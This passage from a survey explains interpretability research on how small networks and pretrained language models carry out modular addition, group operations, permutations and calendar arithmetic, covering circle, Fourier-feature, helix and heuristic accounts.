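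The right answer's score should depend on the difference between $a$ and $b$ in a pizza network but not in a clock network, and in the network with fixed attention it did. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores and the clock formula about 75%. With only one circle, the network was right 32.8% of the time and failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, it was right 91.4% of the time.

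They also measured how the output scores respond to small changes in each number's embedding. An average responds in the same way to a change in either input, but a product generally does not. The responses to the two inputs had a cosine similarity of 0.99 in the network with fixed attention and 0.33 in an ordinary network.

The pizza network had three more circles, on which the numbers go round twice as fast. Two numbers that are nearly opposite on a main circle almost coincide on the matching faster circle, so each faster circle works best for the pairs that its main circle handles worst. With all six circles, the network got every sum right.

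Zhong and colleagues then varied the attention gradually between fixed and ordinary. Networks switched from pizza to clock as the attention moved toward ordinary, and wider networks switched only when it was closer to ordinary. Some networks may have used both algorithms on different circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which the paper leaves largely unexplained. So a network can learn to add without a clear circle, and finding a circle is not enough to identify its algorithm.

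### An approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a modular sum into smaller ones.

Two smaller sums, one modulo 3 and one modulo 5, are enough to find 8 + 11 modulo 15. Modulo 3, both numbers are 2, and 2 + 2 = 1. Modulo 5, they are 3 and 1, which add up to 4. Numbers that share a remainder form a *coset*. From 0 to 14, the first sum narrows the answer to the coset 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and the second narrows it to the coset 4, 9 and 14. The only number in both is 4, which is the right answer.

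A wave that repeats every three numbers has the same value at 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, so a neuron that responds to its peak can detect that coset. This does not work exactly modulo 113, because 113 is prime. But a wave of frequency 14 repeats about every eight numbers, so a neuron that responds strongly to 50 also responds strongly to 42 and 58. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. Each frequency gives different approximate cosets, and the right answer gets the highest total because it belongs to all the active ones.

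They prove that a few frequencies are enough. If the frequencies are random, the right answer leads every wrong answer by more than $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$, provided that the number of frequencies $m$ satisfies

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1},$$

where $n$ is the modulus. For an even chance of a lead of at least a tenth of the right answer's score ($\rho=0.5$, $\delta=0.1$), four frequencies are enough modulo 113. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only eight. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

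Their other evidence comes from fitting simple waves to individual neurons in transformers and in networks without attention, with one to four layers. Replacing the neurons with the fitted waves usually left accuracy intact, although deeper layers of transformers needed waves in $a+b$ as well as in $a$ and $b$ separately. For sums modulo 66, which has several factors, all architectures tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets.

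The exception was a network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned about half as many frequencies as there are numbers. Adding an embedding or a second layer reduced this to a few. This fits the difference between the networks of He and colleagues, which used every frequency, and the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, which used only a few. McCracken and colleagues do not know why the number falls.

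The two papers rely on different kinds of evidence, and both can be right. Zhong and colleagues looked at how a network combines two numbers, while McCracken and colleagues looked at what each neuron responds to and how many frequencies the network needs. But the definition of an approximate coset is loose. It includes any unbroken stretch of the circle, and any neuron that follows a single wave is active over one such stretch. The shared description is therefore less specific than the clock and pizza formulas, which predict different scores and, when only one circle is left, different mistakes.

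### Multiplication as addition of powers

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that earlier studies of networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime analyzed the numbers in the wrong order. According to Nguyen, those studies found that the networks used all frequencies instead of a few, so multiplication seemed to need a different kind of solution.

Every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7:

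| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The lower row gives each number's *discrete logarithm*. The logarithms of 4 and 5 are also 4 and 5, and their sum is 9, which is 3 modulo 6. The number with logarithm 3 is 6, and 4 × 5 = 20 is indeed 6 modulo 7. Multiplying numbers modulo 7 is the same as adding their logarithms modulo 6, so a network can multiply by rotation if it places the numbers on a circle in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5.

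Nguyen trained a transformer like that of Nanda and colleagues to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. Four frequencies stood out in the embeddings when the numbers were sorted by discrete logarithm, but none did in the usual order. In the sorted order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their strength at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order. The same pattern appeared for ten primes and with about 80% of the random starting weights.

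For a network that receives numbers as arbitrary tokens, multiplying the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113 is the same task as adding modulo 112 with different labels, which makes this result less surprising. The network only has to learn an arrangement in which the training equations hold, and does not have to work out any logarithms. The evidence is also mostly descriptive, since Nguyen does not remove the four frequencies to see whether the network fails.

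The same reasoning applies to every finite group in which the order of the two elements does not matter. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) explains that the operation in such a group amounts to one or more modular additions side by side.

### Products that cannot be undone

If the modulus is not prime, multiplication can lose information. Modulo 15, both 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 equal 12, so the other factor cannot be recovered from the product and the 3. The numbers modulo 15 therefore do not form a group under multiplication, and no circle or set of circles can represent them all as rotations.

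Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, propose that a network sorts the numbers into classes by their greatest common divisor with the modulus, and that each class behaves like a group. Modulo 15, the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. Multiplying any two of them gives a member of the same class. Multiplying by 6 leaves each of them unchanged (6 × 12 = 72, which is 12 modulo 15), so 6 is the identity element. Each member also has an inverse in the class, a number that multiplies with it to give 6. The inverse of 12 is 3, since 12 × 3 = 36, which is 6 modulo 15.

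On this account, the network first identifies which class the product belongs to and then uses rotations within that class to choose the answer. The method requires a modulus with no repeated prime factor. Modulo 4, for example, 2 is the only member of its class, but 2 × 2 is 0, which is outside that class.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a transformer trained to multiply modulo 165, where the numbers fall into eight classes. In each of the five larger classes, a few frequencies accounted for at least 94% of the embeddings' strength. One attention head's pattern followed the boundaries between classes. Their formula explained between 71% and 99% of the variation in the output scores, depending on the class. It explained the least for products of numbers that have inverses, the case most like ordinary modular multiplication, so it probably omits part of the network's method. Chen and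 colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. Patching would show whether the network uses the classes.

### Permutations: matrices or cosets

The order of operations matters when shuffling cards. With the cards A, B and C, swapping the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A, but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives C, A, B. Rotations of a circle give the same result in either order, so they cannot fully represent shuffles. Networks can still learn to combine the 120 possible shuffles (*permutations*) of five cards, and researchers have disagreed about how they do it.

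In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the networks use *group representations*. A group representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to every element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, these can be the matrices that rotate a plane. For shuffles of four cards, we can picture the cards as the corners of a tetrahedron, and each shuffle as a rotation or reflection of it. Five cards can be pictured as the corners of a similar shape in four dimensions. A much simpler representation assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

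The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. The embeddings turn the shuffles $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. The neurons multiply them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. The output weights score each possible answer $c$ by the *trace* (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c)^{-1}$, which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

For rotations of a plane, the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the clock's score is a special case. For the four-dimensional representation of five cards, the trace is the number of cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

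Scores based on this representation and the even-or-odd one explained 85% of the variation in a network's output. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the four-dimensional $\rho(ab)$ raised the loss from almost nothing to 7.55, above the 4.79 expected from guessing. Chughtai and colleagues also studied six other groups and found representations in every network, but networks with different starting weights often used different ones. They concluded that networks learn solutions from a shared family, but that which of these a given network learns is somewhat arbitrary.

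Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and found no evidence that the neurons multiply matrices, except for the values 1 and −1 that mark permutations as even or odd. They explain the results with cosets instead. An example of a coset is the set of all shuffles that move the first card to the fifth position.

Suppose we want to know whether two shuffles in a row move the first card to the fifth place. The first shuffle moves that card to some place $k$, and the second moves the card in some place $m$ to the fifth place. The first card ends up there only if $k=m$. A neuron can check this by giving the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, then subtracting the value for $k$ from the value for $m$. The difference is zero only when they match. Since a neuron outputs zero for negative totals, a second neuron with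 the signs reversed is needed to detect the other mismatches. If both neurons output zero, the first card is in the fifth place. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and final place identifies the combined shuffle.

Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons gave more uniform values within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost perfectly uniform within those cosets. They also changed the networks in ways that should be harmless or helpful under their account but not under the matrix account. Reversing the signs of both inputs to the neurons left accuracy at 100%, while reversing only one reduced it to zero. Replacing the neurons' usual activation function with the absolute value cut the loss from 0.000002 to less than a millionth of that, which makes sense if one neuron can then compute what previously took two.

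The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the network's output. In the example, a network that counts matching cosets counts the cards that $ab$ and $c$ put in the same place, and the trace is that number minus one. An output that closely matches the trace therefore supports both accounts equally.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that both accounts were partly right. Each neuron in their networks depended on a single representation and was also uniform on cosets. Both properties follow from a more specific structure, in which the representation's matrices move a small set of vectors among themselves, as rotations and reflections of a tetrahedron move its corners, and each neuron compares two vectors from the set. This structure also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation more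 often than another. The first needs a set of only five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues require an explanation to let a computer prove how accurate a network is in less time than it takes to try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. Proofs based on their own explanation took about a third of that time and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. Proofs based on cosets could not guarantee more than 0% accuracy for any network. Wu and colleagues' explanation also gave no useful guarantee for about half the networks, many of which differed in identifiable ways from what it describes.

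A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, because the method of turning the explanation into a proof may be too cautious. It is more troubling that Wu and colleagues got results in the same direction as Stander and colleagues when they made the same changes to a network that could not be using the coset method. Changing a network can show that a proposed explanation is wrong, but a successful prediction supports the explanation less if a rival explanation predicts the same thing.

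McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will appear in networks trained on any group. That may well be true, since the neurons Wu and colleagues examined were uniform on cosets. But Wu and colleagues' proofs suggest that the conjecture would still leave out much of how the neurons work together.

### Symbols that change meaning in every sequence

All these networks could learn a fixed position or matrix for each token because the tests contained no new elements, as *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) points out for permutations. In language, a symbol's meaning often depends on the text it appears in. The letter $x$ in an algebra problem has whatever value the problem gives it, and a name in a story refers to whoever the author introduced by that name.

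In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on symbols with no fixed meaning. The model learned to predict the next token in sequences of 200 facts such as "mp = k", where each fact combines two elements of a group. The groups had three to ten elements and included modular addition and the symmetries of triangles, squares and pentagons. Each sequence assigned its 16 symbols to group elements at random. The letter "m" might stand for a quarter turn in one sequence and the identity in the next, so giving it a fixed place on a circle would not help.

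The model learned to copy the answer when the same fact had already appeared, and it learned three further methods. Suppose that k, m and p form a group of three elements:

| Method | Facts in the sequence | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commutative copying | mp = k | pm | k |
| Identity recognition | km = m | kp | p |
| Closure-based cancellation | mk = m, mp = k | mm | p |

*Commutative copying* assumes that the order of the two symbols makes no difference. *Identity recognition* uses the fact that k left m unchanged, which means k must leave p unchanged too. *Closure-based cancellation* works by elimination. The answer must be k, m or p, because combining two elements of a group gives another element of the group. Combining m with different elements gives different results, which rules out m and k.

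Using patching, Todd and colleagues found that a single attention head did most of the copying. When they moved this head's activity from a sequence with a copyable answer to a sequence without one, the probability of that answer rose by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. When the exact fact was missing, the copying head attended to the reversed fact.

For identity questions, one head raised the scores of both symbols in the question, and another lowered the score of the symbol that earlier facts had shown to be the identity, so the right answer had the highest score. When the researchers shifted the model's activity towards the pattern typical of identity questions, the model gave both symbols in an ordinary question nearly equal scores. Adding a false fact that made one of them look like the identity then lowered that symbol's score.

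Cancellation also has two parts, one that raises the scores of symbols in the same group and one that lowers the scores of symbols already ruled out. In an example on Todd and colleagues' project page, six symbols had appeared in facts with "h", and the model gave those six high scores when predicting which symbol would follow "h". Patching only the part of the model's activity that seemed to represent group membership changed its answer as expected 99.8% of the time.

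These methods also worked on new groups. The model was almost perfect on eight-element groups that were missing from its training data, even when neither the fact in question nor its reverse had appeared in the sequence. It also did well on some structures that are associative but need not have inverses. It did worse on tables in which every row and column contains each symbol once but associativity can fail, and its accuracy collapsed on arbitrary tables. This collapse is expected, because an arbitrary table offers no basis for working out a missing entry.

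The model correctly answered about 60% of the questions that required chaining facts through associativity. Associativity is part of the definition of a group, so the model had learned some useful consequences of group structure without fully learning the structure. The methods that Todd and colleagues identified could solve 84.7% of the questions that ruled out copying, averaged over sequences of different lengths, and the model got 87.3% right. Associativity accounts for 16.9 points of that 84.7%, and the model often failed on questions that required it, so the model probably uses some other method that the study did not find.

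The same kind of network, trained on the same kind of operation, learned a geometric method when symbols had fixed meanings, as in the work on circles, and learned rules for handling symbols when their meanings were not fixed. Both are structured computations, but a researcher who looked only for circles would miss the second.

### Learned rules that give wrong answers

The model trained by Todd and colleagues learned from solved examples that order does not matter and that a group has an identity element. No sentence in its training data stated either regularity. In *Unraveling Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, Chang, Lin and Wu (2024) made a similar argument about arithmetic. Commutativity and identity are visible in question-answer pairs, so a model can learn them from those pairs and apply them to unseen questions.

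A regularity that holds for most examples can lead a model to wrong answers on the rest. The symmetries of a square, for example, do not all commute, since a quarter turn followed by a flip gives a different result from the same flip followed by the turn. The copying head that Todd and colleagues found still copies reversed facts in such groups. More than 97% of the time, it raised the score of the symbol it attended to, whether or not that symbol was the right answer, so other parts of the model have to correct its errors.

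Xu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *It Ain't That Bad*, studied transformers trained to add numbers with a fixed number of digits. The models did well on new sums of that length but failed systematically on longer ones, treating the longer numbers as equivalent to shorter ones. For example, a model trained on three-digit sums might treat 1,234 + 2,345 as 234 + 345 and answer 579 instead of 3,579.

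Keeping only the last three digits of a number preserves addition modulo 1,000, much as labelling the hours odd or even preserves addition on a clock. It also leaves numbers below 1,000 unchanged. Every sum in the training data that totals less than 1,000 therefore fits both ordinary addition and a rule that ignores the thousands, so a model can get all of these sums right without learning which rule its users had in mind.

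## How pretrained language models add numbers, days and months

A small network trained only on sums can learn to add by rotation, but a language model may add differently, especially since most sums in ordinary text never wrap around. Researchers have still found that models trained on ordinary text contain waves like those in the small networks, though they agree less about how the models use them.

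Most of the models in these studies have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Their developers have published the weights, so anyone can examine and change the models' internal activity. The models had to answer without writing out any steps.

### Fast and slow waves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen questions correctly. The researchers converted each layer's contribution into scores for the possible answers. For 15 and 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near the correct answer, 108. Others raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a number such as 2. The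 MLP part of layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers.

The scores consisted largely of a few waves, which Zhou and colleagues call *Fourier features*. The fast waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, where a period of 10 means that the wave repeats every ten numbers. The slow ones rise and fall only a few times over the whole range. A slow wave has too broad a peak to pick out one number, and a fast wave has too many peaks, but together they can identify the answer. The table scores possible answers to 15 + 93, with equal weight on waves of four periods:

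| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 98 or 118 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 106 or 110 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 107 or 109 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 103 or 113 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

The closest wrong answers are off by ten. They have the right last digit, so only the slow wave counts against them.

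To test whether the model used the waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out of the attention parts, the MLP parts or both. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to these levels:

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLPs therefore seem to contribute most to estimating the size of the answer, while the attention parts matter more for the exact digit. The model's errors are consistent with this. Without slow waves in the MLPs, it gave answers that were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right last digit. Its answers were off by less than 6 when the attention parts lacked fast waves.

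The waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on the sums alone, it reached only 94.4% accuracy, its wrong answers were often off by one, and it showed no sign of the fast waves. A smaller version of GPT-2 reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it number embeddings from a pretrained model and kept them fixed.

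This is good evidence that what a model learns about numbers from ordinary text can help it learn to calculate. It doesn't show that the waves in particular help, because the copied embeddings contained everything the model had learned about numbers in pretraining. Fu and colleagues also found such waves even in a plain count of numbers in text, which is another reason for caution.

Fine-tuning on sums may also have led GPT-2-XL to use waves that it would not otherwise have used. Zhou and colleagues therefore examined GPT-J and Microsoft's Phi-2 without fine-tuning, giving them four worked examples in the prompt. The same fast waves appeared, and 93% of GPT-J's errors and 73% of Phi-2's were multiples of ten. All of GPT-4's errors were also multiples of ten, but this is weak evidence about its internals, since a child who forgets to carry makes the same kind of error.

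### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without any extra training: GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, the models were right 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. The paper proposes that the models represent a number $a$ by its size and its position on four circles,

$$a,\qquad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\quad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100.$$

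Kantamneni and Tegmark call this combination of a line and circles a generalised helix.

To test this by patching, they gave GPT-J a sum with the first number changed, then replaced the activity at that number with what the helix formula predicts for the original number. If the helix contains the information needed for the sum, the score of the original answer should rise. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for the original number. The rise was 6.83 with the circles but not the line, and 3.09 with a polynomial that had as many terms as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. Removing the helix from the model's activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity at that position.

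So GPT-J uses the helix when it adds. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of values, so the model's representation of a number evidently contains more than the helix.

Adding positions along a line gives the right sum only if the positions are precise enough to separate neighbouring numbers such as 62 and 63. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's numbers that explained 99.7% of the variation along it, and then added by position on the line. For sums below 100, this was right less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80% of the time. Neighbouring numbers are much easier to separate on a small circle, where a period of 10 puts them 36° apart.

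The paper's main claim is that the models add by rotation, as the small networks do. On the circle with period 10, this gives the last digit of the sum. In GPT-J, the work seems to be divided by layer:

1. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices of both numbers to the end of the prompt.
2. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum.
3. MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

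The evidence for the middle step is incomplete. Patching shows that a helix for the sum appears at the end of the prompt and affects the answer, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs produce it. They suspect the MLPs use the trigonometric identities, but another method, such as the midpoint algorithm of Zhong and colleagues, could also produce it. This helix had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, so Llama may use additional methods.

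When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Answers that were ten too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than ten, so failure to carry does not seem to explain them. This suggests that the errors arise in the final step, where the scores for numbers ten apart are hard to separate.

### A bag of heuristics

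In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied some of the same models and reached a very different conclusion. They examined how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 add, subtract, multiply and divide. They argue that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers.

The researchers first used patching to find the parts of Llama 3 8B that it uses for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt, and MLPs from about layer 16 onwards produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5%) were enough to get most answers right. They then plotted when each important neuron was active. On 226 − 68, for example, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Another responds because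 the first number is even. Each neuron raises the score of the right answer, 158, only a little, but together they give it the highest score.

A program matched 91% of the important neurons to one of several such rules. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on questions that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other questions fell less. They could also identify the neurons a question depended on from the rules it satisfied alone. Switching off those neurons reduced accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for other rules.

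The questions the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than the ones it got right, but those neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly lower. So errors came more from weak or unreliable rules than from missing ones, contrary to the initial expectation that the model might fail on questions to which too few rules applied.

In Pythia, the rules developed gradually, with no sign of the switch from an earlier method to a general solution that occurs in grokking. But the analysis started with the first saved version of the model that was good at arithmetic, so it would have missed a method that the model stopped using before then.

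### How far the accounts agree

Many of the rules describe how a single neuron follows a wave. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave of period 2. One that responds to results ending in 8 follows a wave of period 10, and one that responds to a range of results could follow part of a slow wave. McCracken and colleagues made a similar point about small networks, where a neuron that follows a wave can also be described as detecting an approximate coset. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features matter but call them a partial view, because other kinds of rule are also involved.

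The rules are also more exact in combination than the word "heuristics" suggests. "Between 100 and 109" and "ends in 8" each fit many numbers, but only 108 fits both. The rules for last digits amount to addition modulo 10, a structured computation, if they cover every pair of digits, and are closer to a collection of shortcuts if they cover only some. The imperfect rules that Nikankin and colleagues found suggest that Llama 3 8B lies somewhere in between.

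The accounts differ more over whether the model ever forms the sum as a separate result. On the helix account, middle layers produce a representation of $a+b$ that later layers can use for something else. On the heuristics account, each neuron may only need to support some answers, with the sum appearing only as the answer with the most support.

In Anthropic's analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other works like a memorised table of single-digit sums, using the final digits 6 and 9 to get an answer ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

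The model also uses this table outside arithmetic problems. When it predicts the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the unit for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 becomes active. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced this unit with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998. So a component for addition contributes to an answer that looks like knowledge of a journal. In (4 + 5) × 3, the model used the 9 as an intermediate result for the multiplication instead of giving it as the answer.

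The evidence about Claude comes from a few examples. As with the Dallas prompt, the researchers traced the paths in an approximate copy of the model, which *Circuit Tracing* calls a replacement model.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Questions about weekdays and months wrap around, so they test more directly whether a language model adds by rotation. The months lie on a circle because of how their names co-occur with other words, but a model doesn't necessarily use that circle to count.

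Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for weekdays and months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave the models 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", which covered every day and every delay from one to seven days. The 144 month prompts covered every month and delays of one to twelve months. The models got this many right:

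| | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 also had the circles, but it did about as well as guessing, which would get 7 of the day problems and 12 of the month problems right. Mistral and Llama failed almost completely when the same sums were written as modular arithmetic, as in "5 + 3 (mod 7) ≡", so they could not apply whatever method they used for the calendar to the mathematical notation.

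To test whether Mistral and Llama used the circles, Engels and colleagues patched them:

1. They used a probe to find the plane in which the weekdays form a circle, at the position of the day's name in the prompt.
2. They moved the point for the day, say Monday, to where another day, say Thursday, should be.
3. They set all other activity at that position to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday remained there.
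4. They measured how far the model's scores shifted from the answer for Monday to the answer for Thursday.

In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing all the activity at that position with activity from a prompt about Thursday. The researchers also tested points inside and outside the circle in Mistral. The model's answer depended mainly on the point's angle, as expected if the angle represents the day.

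This is good evidence that the models identify the day from its position on the circle, but weaker evidence that they add by rotating. The patch would have the same effect on a model that used the circle only to recognise Thursday, then converted Thursday to a number, added, and converted the sum back to a day. The patch also lost its effect at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the later layers, where the models may do the adding.

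### August as the number 8

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied those later layers in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", along with versions for weekdays and the 24-hour clock. When the delay was at most one full cycle, the model correctly answered 82% of the questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. As in the earlier study, it did badly on the same kind of sum written in modular notation.

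The errors already hint that the model does not rotate. With months numbered from 1 and delays of up to two cycles, its accuracy depended on the sum of the starting number and the delay:

| Sum | Months | Weekdays | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to one cycle | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| One to two cycles | 68% | 88% | 81% |
| Two to three cycles | 31% | 25% | 18% |

On a circle, going from November to March is the same rotation as going from January to May, so there is no obvious reason for a model that adds months by rotating to make more errors on the first. But text may contain fewer examples that cross the end of the year, so we can't tell from the errors alone whether the model rotates.

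Feucht and colleagues then searched for the parts of the model's activity that hold the starting month, the delay and the answer. At the end of the prompt, just before the MLP in layer 18, they could change the month or the delay separately, and the model's answer changed as expected more than 90% of the time. After that MLP, they could change the answer as a whole, but could no longer cleanly change the month or the delay. They found the same for weekdays and hours. The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to do the adding, yet a circle for the answer did not reliably appear at the end of the prompt until layers 22 to 25.

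The proposed explanation is that Llama finds the month six months after August by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Patching activations between month questions and ordinary sums, in both directions, tests this explanation.

Inserting the activity that holds the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer "February" rather than "14". Across different sums, this worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without the insertion. The same procedure worked at least 40% of the time for weekdays and hours.

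Feucht and colleagues took the model's activity from "six months after August" and inserted it while the model was processing an ordinary sum. The model then tended to answer 14. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. They suggest that these answers occur because sums of months never reach 100, so the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds.

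Two questions whose answer is March can have different sums, such as 3 and 15. In the second direction, the model gave different numbers for such questions after patching. The two sums would be the same point on a circle of twelve months, so at layer 18 the model evidently had not yet wrapped the sum around.

The model also computed the correct sum for some questions it answered wrongly. For example, it failed to answer that twenty months after October is June, but patching its activity from that question into an ordinary sum produced 30, which is 10 (for October) + 20. The sum was correct in 63% of such interventions on questions the model had answered wrongly. The model had often added correctly and then failed to turn the result into a month, so a test that scored only the answers would have counted these as failures to add.

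### The neurons that add

The sum at layer 18 lies on circles other than the circle of months. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on ordinary addition and found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Using the same probes, they found circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in questions about months, weekdays and hours, whose natural periods are 12, 7 and 24.

The researchers then used the probes to change the sum. "Four months after March" gives 7, or July. Setting the waves to the values for 6 should make the model answer "June", and on average such changes worked across all the tasks. However, the new waves had to be ten times as strong as the original ones, and the effect varied between prompts, with hardly any effect on "Three months after January". The waves therefore affect the answer, but later layers probably use other information too.

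Most of the adding in layer 18 depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the neurons in that layer. Feucht and colleagues chose them because their output falls largely in the part of the activity that holds the result of an ordinary sum. Nearly all the neurons that met the same test for months, weekdays or hours were among these 28. The table shows accuracy when the researchers switched off the 28 neurons, and when they switched off all the others in that layer instead:

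| | Normal | Without the 28 | With only the 28 in layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% |

The neurons form groups, one for each period. For four hours after 18:00, the sum is 22, and the group with period 5 produces the position of 2 on its circle because 22 divided by 5 leaves a remainder of 2. The group with period 2 contains two neurons. When the researchers switched off only those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers, such as an odd number next to an even one. Waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so the model needs slower waves to tell a sum of 4 (April) from a sum of 14 (February).

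Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. This could help fill the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left, because addition by rotation requires a way to multiply waves. In the questions about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons had one sum that depended mainly on the starting time and another that depended mainly on the delay. Feucht and colleagues suggest that this helps the model combine the time and the delay.

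These results also fit parts of both the helix and heuristics accounts. A neuron for odd sums would fit well in a bag of heuristics. But the model forms a sum that it can turn into a number, a month or an hour, and heuristics that vote for particular answers would not transfer between tasks so easily. *A geometric calculator*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI company where several of the researchers work, describes this as an efficient reuse of the model's machinery. That seems plausible, since training on ordinary text favors learning to add numbers much more than learning a separate method for months.

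The account is least clear for weekdays, which, unlike months, have no standard numbers. When Feucht and colleagues patched from weekdays to sums, the results fitted best if Monday was 5, but changing the waves worked best if Saturday was 0. These may be the same numbering, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and 10 and 0 have the same values on waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers say they do not understand how the model numbers the days, but switching off the 28 neurons shows that it uses those neurons for weekdays too.

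### From the circle to the sum

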